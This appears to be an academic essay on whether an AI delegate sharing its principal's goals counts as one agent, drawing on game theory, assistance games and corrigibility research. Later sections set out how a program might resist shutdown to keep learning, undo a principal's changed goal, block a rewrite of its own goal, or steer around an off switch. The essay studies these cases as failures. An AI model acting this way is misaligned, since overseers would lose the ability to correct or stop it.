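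The agent normal form replaces each player with a set of agents, one for every situation in which she might have to choose. Each agent chooses only the action for its own situation and receives the original player's payoff. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) describes the result as "a team of identically motivated agents".

This seems to support the one-agent view. Ada at noon and Ada at two o'clock make separate choices and have the same payoffs, but they are one person. If separate choices don't make her two agents, perhaps they don't make her and the program two agents either.

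However, the division can change which choices are stable. Suppose Ada can close the shop at noon and make £100. If she stays open, she must choose at two o'clock between baking plain loaves, which will earn nothing that day, and festival buns, which will earn £200. As a single player, she compares whole plans, so she stays open and bakes buns.

Now treat Ada at noon and Ada at two o'clock as separate agents. If the first expects the second to bake plain loaves, she closes. The shop is then shut at two o'clock, so it makes no difference what the second agent would have baked, and plain loaves are as good a choice for her as buns. Neither agent can do better by changing only her own choice, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But they earn £100 instead of £200, and a single player would never settle for that. (van Damme states that the two forms have the same equilibria when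 nobody randomises. The example shows that this holds in only one direction, since an equilibrium for the agents may not be one for the player.)

van Damme gives another case, about mistakes, which we can adapt to the shop. Somebody has to count the till in the evening. The count is worth the same to Ada whether she or Ben does it, and worth nothing if it is wrong. If she regards herself that evening as one more agent who might slip up, she will leave the job to whoever is less likely to make a mistake, and this may be Ben. If she regards her evening's work as part of her own plan, and considers only other people's mistakes, she will do it herself. Her payoffs are the same either way, but the advice depends on whether we count her later self as a separate agent.

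A single agent differs from a team in that it can change all of its choices at once, whereas each member of a team can change only her own. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call strategies "person-by-person optimal" when no decision-maker can improve the result alone, and point out that such strategies are not in general the best for the team. Radner proved in 1962 that they are the best for a class of problems in which the payoff is a smooth, strictly concave function of the members' actions, which means roughly that it has a single rounded peak. If Ada and the program each controlled one dial on an oven, and the quality of the bread had a peak of this kind, they could find the best setting by adjusting their dials in turn. If there were several peaks, they could get stuck on a lower one.

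### The coordinator

A defender of the one-agent view can reply that we may always describe a team as a single decision-maker that chooses everybody's rules. Nayyar and colleagues show how to do this for teams whose members share some of their information. Suppose that Ada and the program both know whether it is a festival week. Only Ada sees whether there is a queue, and only the program sees whether the stock is low. Ada then decides whether to open a second till, and the program decides whether to order flour. The construction has five steps:

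1. Separate what both parties know from what only one of them knows. Here the common information is whether it is a festival week.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information.
3. Let the coordinator give each party a prescription, which is a rule that says what to do for each thing the party might see privately. The program's prescription might be to order if the stock is low and otherwise do nothing.
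4. Let each party look at its private information and do what the prescription says.
5. For each possible state of the common information, find the pair of prescriptions with the highest expected payoff.

The coordinator never learns whether there is a queue, and doesn't need to, because the prescription covers both possibilities. Every pair of strategies for Ada and the program corresponds to one strategy for the coordinator, and vice versa. So the coordinator's best result is also the best the two of them can achieve.

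The construction also makes the best strategies easier to find. Ada's information can take four forms, since it may or may not be a festival week and there may or may not be a queue. A strategy gives her a yes or no for each, so she has 2⁴ = 16 strategies. The program also has 16, which makes 256 pairs to compare. But the coordinator can deal with festival weeks and ordinary weeks separately. In either kind of week, each party has four prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to compare, or 32 in all.

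*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same method to a person and a robot. The two play a game in which both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ, so it tries to maximise a reward it doesn't fully know. Both see the state and each other's actions, so θ is the only private information.

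They prove that for every game of this kind there is a problem for one decision-maker in which, for any pair of strategies in the game, some strategy earns the same total reward. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which someone acts repeatedly on a changing situation that she can't fully observe. It has one hidden state for each combination of a state of the world and a possible value of θ, so ten states of the shop and three things Ada might want make 30. The robot can therefore play its part in a best pair of strategies by keeping track of only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

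The coordinator can still have a very large number of choices. As *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, at each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a decision rule for the person, which gives an action for every value of θ. If Ada had four possible actions and θ had ten possible values, the coordinator would have 4¹⁰ rules to consider, or just over a million.

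An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how closely the two parts of a best plan can depend on each other. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each. She makes two items, and then a robot that has watched her makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. When θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she cared mostly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

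Her action makes sense only as part of a plan for both of them, just as one hand grips a jar only because the other is turning the lid. But the plan succeeds only if the robot draws the right conclusion from what it sees, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the best pair of strategies is what the two could achieve with perfect coordination before the person learns θ, and that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game. The reduction assumes that somebody could program both parties to follow a set policy, which they call clearly infeasible in practice.

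### Left or right

A smaller example shows what goes wrong without a coordinator. The shop's yard has a left gate and a right gate. Ada can see from an upstairs window which one the delivery van needs, and each is equally likely. The delegate in the yard can't see the van and has time to open only one gate. Opening the correct gate is worth 10 to each of them, and opening the wrong one is worth 0. If Ada can't send a signal, the delegate has to guess, and the expected value is ½·10 + ½·0 = 5.

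Ada now has a bell that she can ring once or twice. The table shows the expected value to both parties for each combination of rules.

| | Delegate opens left on one ring, right on two | Delegate opens right on one ring, left on two | Delegate ignores the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada rings once for left, twice for right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ada rings twice for left, once for right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ada rings the same number of times whatever she sees | 5 | 5 | 5 |

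A coordinator would choose one of the two combinations worth 10, and it wouldn't matter which. Ada and the delegate could both work this out and still aim for different ones. If each picked one of the two informative rules by tossing a coin, they would match half the time, and the expected value would be 5. The bell would then be worth nothing to them, although with an agreed code it is worth 5 every time a van comes.

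They could also get stuck in the bottom right of the table, where neither can improve matters alone. Ada gains nothing by ringing the bell informatively if the delegate ignores it, and the delegate gains nothing by listening if her ringing carries no information.

A shared utility function therefore does not guarantee common action. The theory with one decision-maker predicts a payoff of 10, while the theory with two allows 10, 5 or 0.

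Ada and the delegate could agree on a code beforehand, but then the agreement, rather than the shared goal, would explain how they coordinate. The same applies if both run the same software. Two copies of a program that always chooses the first option on its list would choose the same code, but the order of the list is not part of their utility function. If one copy's list were in a different order, the two could get 0 even though both assign the same value to each outcome.

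Experience would help, but not necessarily right away. If the delegate opens the wrong gate, both learn that their rules don't match. If both then switch, their rules still don't match. If each switches with a probability of one half, there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them switches, so they may need several more vans before their rules match.

The example refutes the argument that we can treat two parties as one because nothing would turn out differently if we did. It doesn't prove that Ada and the delegate are two agents, because one person can have the same problem. Ada might move a jar to the left of the shelf in the morning to remind herself to order rye flour, and by evening think it meant white flour. We would still call her one person who had forgotten her own code.

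### Unity of purpose

Some philosophers reach something like the one-agent view without formal models. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues that describing an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce makes sense only if the organism has unity of purpose. This means that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. A polar bear's fur, fat and hunting skills, for example, all help it to leave descendants.

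The parts of a single organism do not always serve the same goal. Some mice, for example, carry a set of genes called the t-haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of half. It therefore spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes, even though mice with two copies often die before birth or are sterile.

Okasha's condition, a lack of conflict between parts, is necessary for a body to count as one agent, but it is not sufficient to make separate things one agent. Identical twins have the same genes, and so in the relevant sense the same evolutionary interests, but they are two organisms. Daniel Janzen suggested in 1977 that all the aphids descended without sex from one mother are a single evolutionary individual whose parts are scattered. Counting aphids this way may suit the study of evolution, but it works poorly for counting agents, because an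 aphid on one rosebush does not respond to what happens to its sister on another.

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that a commitment to overall rational unity makes someone one agent, rather than a single body or a single stream of consciousness. This commitment involves resolving contradictions among one's beliefs, ranking one's preferences together, and acting on the conclusions. People take it on because they have projects that require it. Several people with a joint project may therefore form one agent, and one human being may contain more than one agent if he has projects that he never tries to reconcile.

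Suppose Ada and her sister run the shop together. They tell each other everything relevant, argue until they reach a conclusion, and act on it, even if one of them would have decided differently alone. Rovane could count them as one agent in running the shop, even though each decides for herself what to have for dinner.

On Rovane's account, shared deliberation could make two parties one agent, and a common utility function would be neither necessary nor enough. The sisters may start with different preferences and settle their differences by argument. Ada and the delegate at the gates have identical preferences over what happens to the van, but they haven't reasoned together. The planning program's ranking of outcomes may match Ada's exactly, but it can't take part in an argument about whether profit is worth pursuing.

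Another argument is that separate systems can supply the things an agent needs. Some writers on artificial intelligence list four: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to carry out a plan. Ben has all four. But if a planner only prints the best order, it supplies the planning and Ada supplies the rest. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies almost everything except the goal, which is the patient's. We might then say that Ada and her planner are one agent because neither supplies all four.

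This describes the planner well, but Ada and the planner now count as one agent because the planner has no goal, not because it shares Ada's. Ben, who has everything on the list, would remain a second agent even if he wanted exactly what Ada wants. The argument may also count too much as part of an agent. Ada buys the means to carry out her plans, so if whatever supplies a missing ingredient is part of the agent, the mill is part of Ada, and presumably also part of the bakery across the road.

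In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) consider the whole system instead. They say that a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions that tend towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They argue that a group of fairly simple agents can have functional agency because of how its members interact. By this standard, Ada and the delegate might form an agent if their codes match, because between them they open whichever gate the van needs. If their codes don't match, they open the wrong gate every time despite sharing a goal, and they don't adapt unless they correct this.

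Miehling and colleagues' view also doesn't require the members to stop being agents. Franklin and Graesser thought that Sumpy was both one agent and a group of four agents, and Ada, Ben and the pair of them could likewise be three agents. Even if a shared goal helped to create a larger agent, this would not show that the delegate had stopped being an agent.

### Team reasoning

Ada and the delegate had trouble at the gates because two codes were equally good. But coordination is hard to explain with game theory even when one option is better for everybody. Suppose that Ada has the bread, Ben has the stall, and their phones aren't working. Each must drive to one of two markets. They make £200 each if they meet at the north market, £100 each if they meet at the south market, and nothing if they go to different markets. In the table, Ada's earnings come first.

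| | Ben goes north | Ben goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Ada goes north | £200, £200 | £0, £0 |
| Ada goes south | £0, £0 | £100, £100 |

This is the Hi-Lo game. *Team Reasoning* lists its three Nash equilibria. Ada and Ben may both choose the high option, both choose the low one, or each choose at random, with a one-third chance of choosing high. In the last case they would each make about £67 on average.

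Nearly everyone thinks Ada and Ben should go north. But under the usual principle of game theory, Ada should do whatever is best given what she expects Ben to do. If she expects him to go south, she should go south. What he does depends on what he expects of her, and that depends on what he thinks she expects of him. This reasoning never rules out the south market.

Caring more about each other doesn't help them either. If Ada adds Ben's earnings to her own, she values meeting at the north market at £400, meeting at the south market at £200 and failing to meet at nothing, which is the same game with every number doubled. Their interests already coincide completely, so a shared goal can't be what they lack.

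The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden suggest that the missing element is a way of reasoning. Bacharach (2006) says in *The Hi-Lo Paradox, from Beyond Individual Choice* that people sometimes reason as members of a team. Each works out which combination of actions would best achieve the team's goal, then does her part in it. In this game the best combination is for both to go north, so Ada goes north without having to predict what Ben will do and find her best reply.

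*Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* describes the change as a shift from asking "What should I do?" to asking "What should we do?" This changes who is deciding, not what anyone wants. Most supporters of team reasoning think that no plausible change in people's payoffs could explain the same choices. An explanation based on Ben's enjoyment of doing his part in the best joint plan would still depend on his thinking of himself and Ada as one. If he valued doing his part at more than £100, he would go north whatever he expected Ada to do, but he would be enjoying acting as a member of a team.

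Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that it can be rational to choose the outcome that is best for everyone, given that one identifies with the group. The theories they discuss hold that teams can be agents, which fits the one-agent view better than ordinary game theory does. But having identical payoffs doesn't ensure that people identify with the group. Ada and Ben had identical payoffs before either thought of the problem as "ours", and they could have identical payoffs without ever doing so.

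Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how a team forms. For Bacharach, identifying with a group is a psychological change that a person can undergo without being sure that the others have. A careful team member therefore allows for people who don't think as she does. Suppose each of the two drivers has a probability w of thinking as a team member, and otherwise goes south out of habit. If team members go north, the expected earnings per person are £200·w² + £100·(1 − w)². If they go south, everybody earns £100. North is better only when w is more than two-thirds. Going north gives £163 at w = 0.9 but only £75 at w = 0.5, where even a loyal team member should go south.

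Sugden holds that people form a team only so far as they regard themselves as belonging to one, and that this involves having certain beliefs about how the others reason. So if Ada has no reason to think that Ben reasons as part of a team, she isn't yet in one with him, however much she would like to be. This makes teams harder to form than they are for Bacharach. (Schmid's claim that some goals belong to people jointly is a related idea, but it concerns the goal and not the reasoning.)

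Team reasoning solves Hi-Lo because the question "What should we do?" has one best answer. It doesn't solve the problem at the gates because the question has two best answers there, so even two fully committed team members could use opposite codes, one for ringing and the other for listening.

### What has to be added to a shared goal

The delegate at the gates needs a reason to choose one code over the others. The reason might be an explicit agreement, a precedent from last week, or the fact that one code seems more natural, as "once for left" may to people who read from left to right. Each party must also expect the other to use that code, since Ada gains nothing by following it if she thinks the delegate will ignore it. If they are to act as one for long, they also need a way to change the code together. If Ada decides that three rings will now mean "close both gates" and doesn't tell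 the delegate, the arrangement fails the first time she uses the new signal.

A designer can supply all of this to machines more easily than Ada can supply it to Ben. Suppose the same person wrote one program to watch the shelves and another to watch the queue. She can give them the same probabilities and build the coordinator's prescriptions into each. The assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called infeasible for a person and a robot is then true. We can reasonably call these two programs one agent in two places, at least as long as the prescriptions cover whatever happens. When something happens that the designer didn't provide for, it matters again whether the programs can work out a new plan together.

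The case for a single agent is weaker with Ada and her planning program, because nobody programs Ada. She can learn its codes and check that its probabilities match hers, and on most days they may act as one. But this lasts only while she still wants what she wanted when the designer copied her goal. If she comes to care about local mills as well as profit, we will need two utility functions to explain what happens in the shop. On the one-agent view, one agent would then have become two, although the program had not changed.

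## Copying a principal's goal and deferring to the principal

Ada's planning program conflicts with her once she starts to care about local mills, but a delegate with a deferring goal would have changed with her. Until then, we could say that either delegate "has Ada's goals". The phrase has a second ambiguity, which can cause trouble even if Ada never changes her mind.

### Goals that refer to oneself

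In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant recalls how King Francis I of France promised to want whatever the emperor Charles V wanted. Charles wanted Milan, and the two rulers fought several wars over it.

Suppose Ada wants a cup of coffee and would say "I want a coffee". If Ben copies this word for word, he wants a coffee for himself, and they are rivals when only one cup is left in the pot. He could instead copy her ranking of the outcomes, which puts Ada getting the coffee first.

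| Who gets the last cup | Ada's utility | Ben's, if he copies her words | Ben's, if he copies her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can write the wish as a function w(x, outcome), which is 1 if person x gets the coffee and 0 otherwise. Ada maximises w(Ada, outcome). Ben can maximise either w(Ben, outcome) or w(Ada, outcome), and he shares Ada's utility function only if he maximises the second.

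*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) specifies that the robot should maximise value *for* the human, which rules out copying the human's goals word for word. But even a delegate that treats Ada's goals as goals for Ada, not for itself, can't achieve all of them by acting on them directly. If Ada wants to win a prize with a loaf she has baked herself, the delegate would defeat her purpose by baking the loaf.

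### When the principal changes her mind

Suppose the shop makes £1,000 a week with flour from the usual mill and £900 with flour from a local one. At first Ada cares only about profit. Later she comes to think that buying locally is worth £150 a week to her. Let θ stand for what she wants, and let u(outcome, θ) be the value of an outcome given θ.

| Supplier | Value when Ada wants only profit | Value when she also wants to buy locally |
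|---|---|---|
| Usual mill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Local mill | 900 | 1,050 |

A delegate with a copied goal maximises a fixed function, u(outcome), shown in the middle column. It keeps ordering from the usual mill after Ada has changed her mind. If she moves the order to the local mill, the delegate has a reason to move it back, because by its own function the change costs £100 a week. It has the same reason to stop a technician from rewriting its goal. A delegate with a deferring goal maximises u(outcome, θ), so it orders from the local mill once it learns that θ has changed.

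This suggests a test. We change the principal's goal, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the delegate's behaviour changes.

When we hold "everything else" fixed, we must still let the delegate's evidence change, since even the most deferential delegate will carry on as before if it can't know that Ada has changed her mind. We should hold fixed whatever the delegate gains by pleasing her. Ben may switch mills only because he expects Ada to pay him for it, and we would find this out by fixing his pay. The old and new goals must also require different actions. If the local mill were the cheaper one, both delegates would buy from it and the test wouldn't distinguish them.

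A thermostat responds only to its setting, whereas a delegate that defers to its principal responds to anything that bears on what the principal wants. When a householder turns the dial from 20 degrees to 18, the thermostat heats the house to 18, so it appears to defer to her. But if she comes to prefer a cooler house and leaves the dial alone, it keeps heating to the old setting, even if she is sweating.

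If Ada's goals change over time, we also have to say which of them the delegate defers to. A delegate that scored each year by what she wanted at the end of it could do well by talking her into wanting something easy. One that scored the year by what she wanted at the start would have a reason to keep her from changing her mind, just as a delegate with a copied goal does. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that we can model a system that learns its values either as one agent with a probability for each set of values or as a series of agents that each determine the values of the next. The second model makes it easy to see why today's delegate might want to influence what tomorrow's delegate learns.

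### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. In their game, θ is fixed but the robot is uncertain about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's utility is whatever the result is worth to the person.

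Suppose Ada's program is deciding whether to book a stall at the festival. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a stall being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10, perhaps because she hates crowds. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6·10 + 0.4·(−10) = 2. If the program waits and Ada never makes mistakes, she allows the booking when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6, and the program should wait.

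Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

If Ada makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6·(1 − e)·10 + 0.4·e·(−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the program's chance of being wrong if it books the stall. In general, if a stall is good with probability p, where p is at least a half, waiting beats booking when e is less than 1 − p. So the program sensibly defers to Ada only if she is less likely than it is to make a mistake, rather than obeying her regardless.

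A program that was certain the stall was good would expect 10 from booking and 10 − 10e from waiting. It would gain nothing by waiting if Ada were infallible, and it would lose if she weren't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a program is sometimes right not to defer. If a driverless car is taking a toddler to nursery, the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it's clear what the car should do and the child's judgement is poor.

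Waiting is also useful because Ada's choice depends on what is good for her, so her pressing the switch is evidence that booking would be a mistake. If lightning switched the program off 30% of the time instead, whatever the stall was worth, waiting would give 0.7·2 = 1.4, which is less than booking at once would give.

(A fixed e is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula on which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of it, Ada would choose wrongly about 27% of the time if the stall was worth plus or minus 10, and about 48% of the time if it was worth plus or minus 1.)

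A designer shouldn't make the program as doubtful as possible, because a program that doubts everything has to ask about everything, or can't tell which proposals are worth making. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' finding that the robot needs a fine balance between too much certainty and too much doubt to be useful. In the game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the robot a signal about her preferences, which it uses to estimate her utilities. The paper similarly concludes that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough.

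Waiting for Ada doesn't show that the program has a deferring goal. The probability of 0.4 could reflect doubt about the weather rather than about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly might still need an off switch, because the person might know something about the world that the robot didn't. A delegate with a copied goal would defer to Ada about the rain for the same reason. But if she changed her goal, the delegate would treat her objections as evidence about the weather and ignore them once it had seen the forecast.

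### When both know something

Ada may also lack information that her delegate has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* with an example about deleting files. A person and her assistant have the same utility function, and both know this. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that would delete the files, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the utility of running the code, compared with 0 for not running it.

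| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The expected value is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she knows that any code it asks about is modern, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best they can do.

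So a delegate with exactly its principal's goal may bypass a perfectly rational principal, and she should want it to. When it acts without consulting her, it is following a joint plan like one a coordinator would choose. Garber and colleagues show that one party can make all the decisions if it knows everything the other knows, or if the other can tell it everything.

Between these extremes, the assistant doesn't always defer more when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks her. When she can see the whole number, it does better to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues caution that the function the two parties maximise may not capture everything the person cares about. For instance, she might want the assistant to ask her even when asking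 lowers the score.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn whether an action is good only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If there were other ways to find out, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then choose for itself.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on LessWrong, develops this into a general objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as part of a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Russell co-invented the off-switch game.

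Suppose Ada wants the shop to be famous for one thing, and her program thinks that bread, cakes and pies are equally likely. If it knew which, it could achieve a result worth 10. Ada is less efficient, and would achieve 7 without it. The program might consider three plans:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make some of each | 4 |
| Let Ada switch it off and run the shop herself | 7 |
| Avoid being switched off, watch Ada until it knows what she wants, then run the shop | 9 |

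The last plan is worth 9, which is 10 minus 1 for the delay. Without that plan, the program would let Ada switch it off because she knows what to aim for, even though it is better at running shops than she is. This is the kind of deference its designers hoped for. But once the program has learned all it can from her, it has no further reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off today.

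The program was willing to leave the shop to Ada only because it expected her to pursue her real goal well. If she does, her actions are evidence of what that goal is, so the designers would have trouble making the program believe that watching her will teach it nothing.

A program may remain uncertain about a person's goal after using all the available evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single choice may not fully reveal a person's goal, even if she never makes mistakes, when that choice is best for two different goals. Suppose Ada is equally likely to want the cheapest flour, which only one mill sells, or the earliest delivery, which that mill and one other offer. If she wants the earliest delivery, she is equally likely to choose either mill. If she orders from the cheap mill, the probability that she wants cheap flour rises only to ½·1 / (½·1 + ½·½) =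 ⅔.

But the program has no reason to defer either if it can't resolve its doubt about the principal's goal. It will average over the goals that remain possible and act on the result, as if it had a single fixed utility function.

If the program correctly learns what Ada wants, she gets 9 instead of 7. The LessWrong article accepts that if designers could specify a way of learning that reliably led to the right goal, they could let the system proceed. The worry is that they will specify the learning method wrongly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a joke about a system that serves human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is somewhat unsure which colour people prefer, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

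I think this shows that a deferring goal has a copied part. The program follows Ada's changes of mind about flour, but it relies on a rule for what counts as evidence of her wants, and somebody wrote that rule at a particular time. Suppose she says, "From now on, go by what I tell you and not by what I buy." If the rule gives most weight to purchases, the program will treat her instruction as just more weak evidence. We can therefore apply the changed-goal test both to what Ada wants and to how she wants the delegate to interpret her, and a delegate may pass one test and fail the other.

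### A mistake in the delegate's rule

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what a small error in such a rule could do. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

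The faulty system then values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever θ is. If it listens to the person and correctly concludes that θ is 1, it only becomes more inclined to take the risk. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the person's expected value. Since she can never get more than 2, she expects a loss whatever she recommends.

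An off switch doesn't help if the system can choose to ignore it, because the system has no reason to obey. Carey next supposes that somebody hard-codes the system to shut down on command. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 if the system works properly and 0 if it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

This works only if the system can't avoid the situation in which she can give the command. If it can, the faulty system avoids that situation. A large reward for shutting down leads even the correct system to shut down when nobody needs it to. Carey also tries setting the reward to exactly what the system would have expected to gain by staying on. Even a tiny benefit or drawback to avoiding the switch then determines whether the system avoids it.

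The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply to Carey's faulty system, which has an incorrect model of how θ affects value. The system therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but Carey argues that an off switch is there for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. The system also fails the changed-goal test, because it makes the same choice whichever goal the person has, even though its designers meant it to defer and it does consult her goal.

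### Deference as the goal

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to get good results for the person, and it stops when deferring no longer helps. In a proposal about corrigibility, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, suggests making deference the goal itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition on which a corrigible system cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, although rational agents normally have reasons to resist. For comparison, it describes an employee who can prevent his employer from firing him by using legal technicalities or manipulating people.

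In *0. CAST*, Harms argues that corrigibility should be a system's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe that goal as empowering certain people to guide, correct and control the system, and contrast it with giving the system a fixed set of values.

Of the three plans, avoiding the switch and then running the shop well for Ada scored highest because the program counted only results. If its goal is instead that Ada should be able to correct it, that plan scores badly however good the cakes are. This is so even after the program has learned everything about what she wants, so it still has a reason to defer.

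Harms also argues that corrigibility, unlike other goals, doesn't lead a program to protect it from change. A program designed to pursue profit will try to keep that goal, whereas an almost corrigible program should help its designers make it more corrigible, so they may be able to correct their early mistakes. He thinks that nearly every other goal either lacks this property or isn't useful.

The proposal is still mostly an idea. Harms offered a mathematical measure of corrigibility, but later added a note that it had "failed catastrophically", and he now sees a flaw in his argument that systems that are almost corrigible would improve. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, said that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, published the next month, the researcher Jeremy Gillen doubted that an early attempt at it would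 make a superintelligent system behave any better.

Keeping Ada in control can also conflict with doing what she wants. If she goes on holiday and wants to hear nothing about the shop, a delegate that cares only about her control has a reason to keep telephoning. Its designers could define control so that she can choose not to be asked, but a mistake in that definition could be as hard to correct as Carey's sign error. Harms himself regards manipulation as the hard part. A delegate could leave Ada free to correct it while making sure that she never saw a reason to.

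### Does perfect deference make the delegate a component?

Suppose somebody solves these problems and Ada gets a delegate that always follows her goals, even when they change. The case for calling the two of them one agent is then stronger than it was with a copied goal. When Ada starts to care about local mills, the delegate does too, much as her hands follow her changes of mind, so we never need two utility functions to explain what happens in the shop. The delegate's goal also has no definite content without hers. If Ada, in turn, wanted only what the delegate wanted, neither would have any reason to order one kind of flour rather than another.

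However, the delegate has to work out what Ada wants, often from very little evidence, whereas her hands don't. It must compare how likely she and it are to be wrong, decide which questions are worth interrupting her for, and notice if a message in her name comes from someone else. Harms used to suspect that corrigibility was incompatible with agency, but now calls it "deeply compatible with agency".

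The more thoroughly a delegate defers to Ada, the more judgement of its own it needs. A switch that cuts the power carries out her command with no judgement. Following her instructions takes some, because instructions can be vague. Following her wishes takes more, because she has never considered most of the choices that will come up. For example, if the local mill's workers go on strike, the delegate may have to predict what she would think about buying from it.

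Judgement alone may not make something an agent. Our visual system judges the shapes of objects from patchy evidence, and we treat it as part of a person. Unlike the visual system, the delegate chooses among actions by their expected results, as when it decides whether to telephone Ada or order the flour. If she stops answering the telephone, it tries a letter. By the standard of adjustment, it has a goal, which is that Ada should get what she wants. Although it never chose to be something that adopts her goals, it fits Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption even better than the planning program did, because it pursues local flour only as long as it believes that Ada wants it.

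The delegate can also be a component, since a part of a larger agent may itself be an agent. Suppose Ben defers to Ada about everything to do with the shop. We could reasonably say that they run it as one agent. But if Ada is away when the strike begins and Ben cancels the order because he is sure she would want him to, he has worked out what she would want himself, and he might have been wrong.

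## When a delegate with different goals serves the principal better

When other people plan around her delegate, Ada may get more of what she wants from one whose goal differs from hers. If the delegate deals only with stock, ovens and the weather, which behave the same whatever it is trying to do, then one that always wants what Ada wants is roughly the best she could have.

### Commitment through a delegate

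Suppose a café owes Ada £300, and taking it to court would cost her £400 that she couldn't recover. She wouldn't sue, and the café's owner knows this, so he doesn't pay. Ada then hands the debt to a collector who sues everyone who doesn't pay, because his other debtors would stop paying if he let one of them off. The owner now expects to be sued, so he pays. The collector cares about his reputation and not about Ada's £300, but she gets her money, less his fee, because he is willing to sue when she isn't.

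The economist Thomas Schelling described this use of delegates in the 1950s. He thought that a delegate can commit its principal through instructions that are hard to change or motives that differ from the principal's. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a motorist can, because it has to consider future claims. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he added harsher examples, such as extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money. *Strategic delegation* quotes his remark that it may be rational "to select irrational partners or agents".

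*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* says that we may view a delegate with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player. The word "device" suits a solicitor's clerk with orders to post a letter on Friday better than it suits the debt collector, whose threat works only because he has something of his own to lose.

### Two bakeries

Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) applied the idea to firms whose owners hire managers. John Vickers (1985) and Steven Sklivas (1987) got similar results, although Vickers's managers cared about profit and output rather than profit and revenue.

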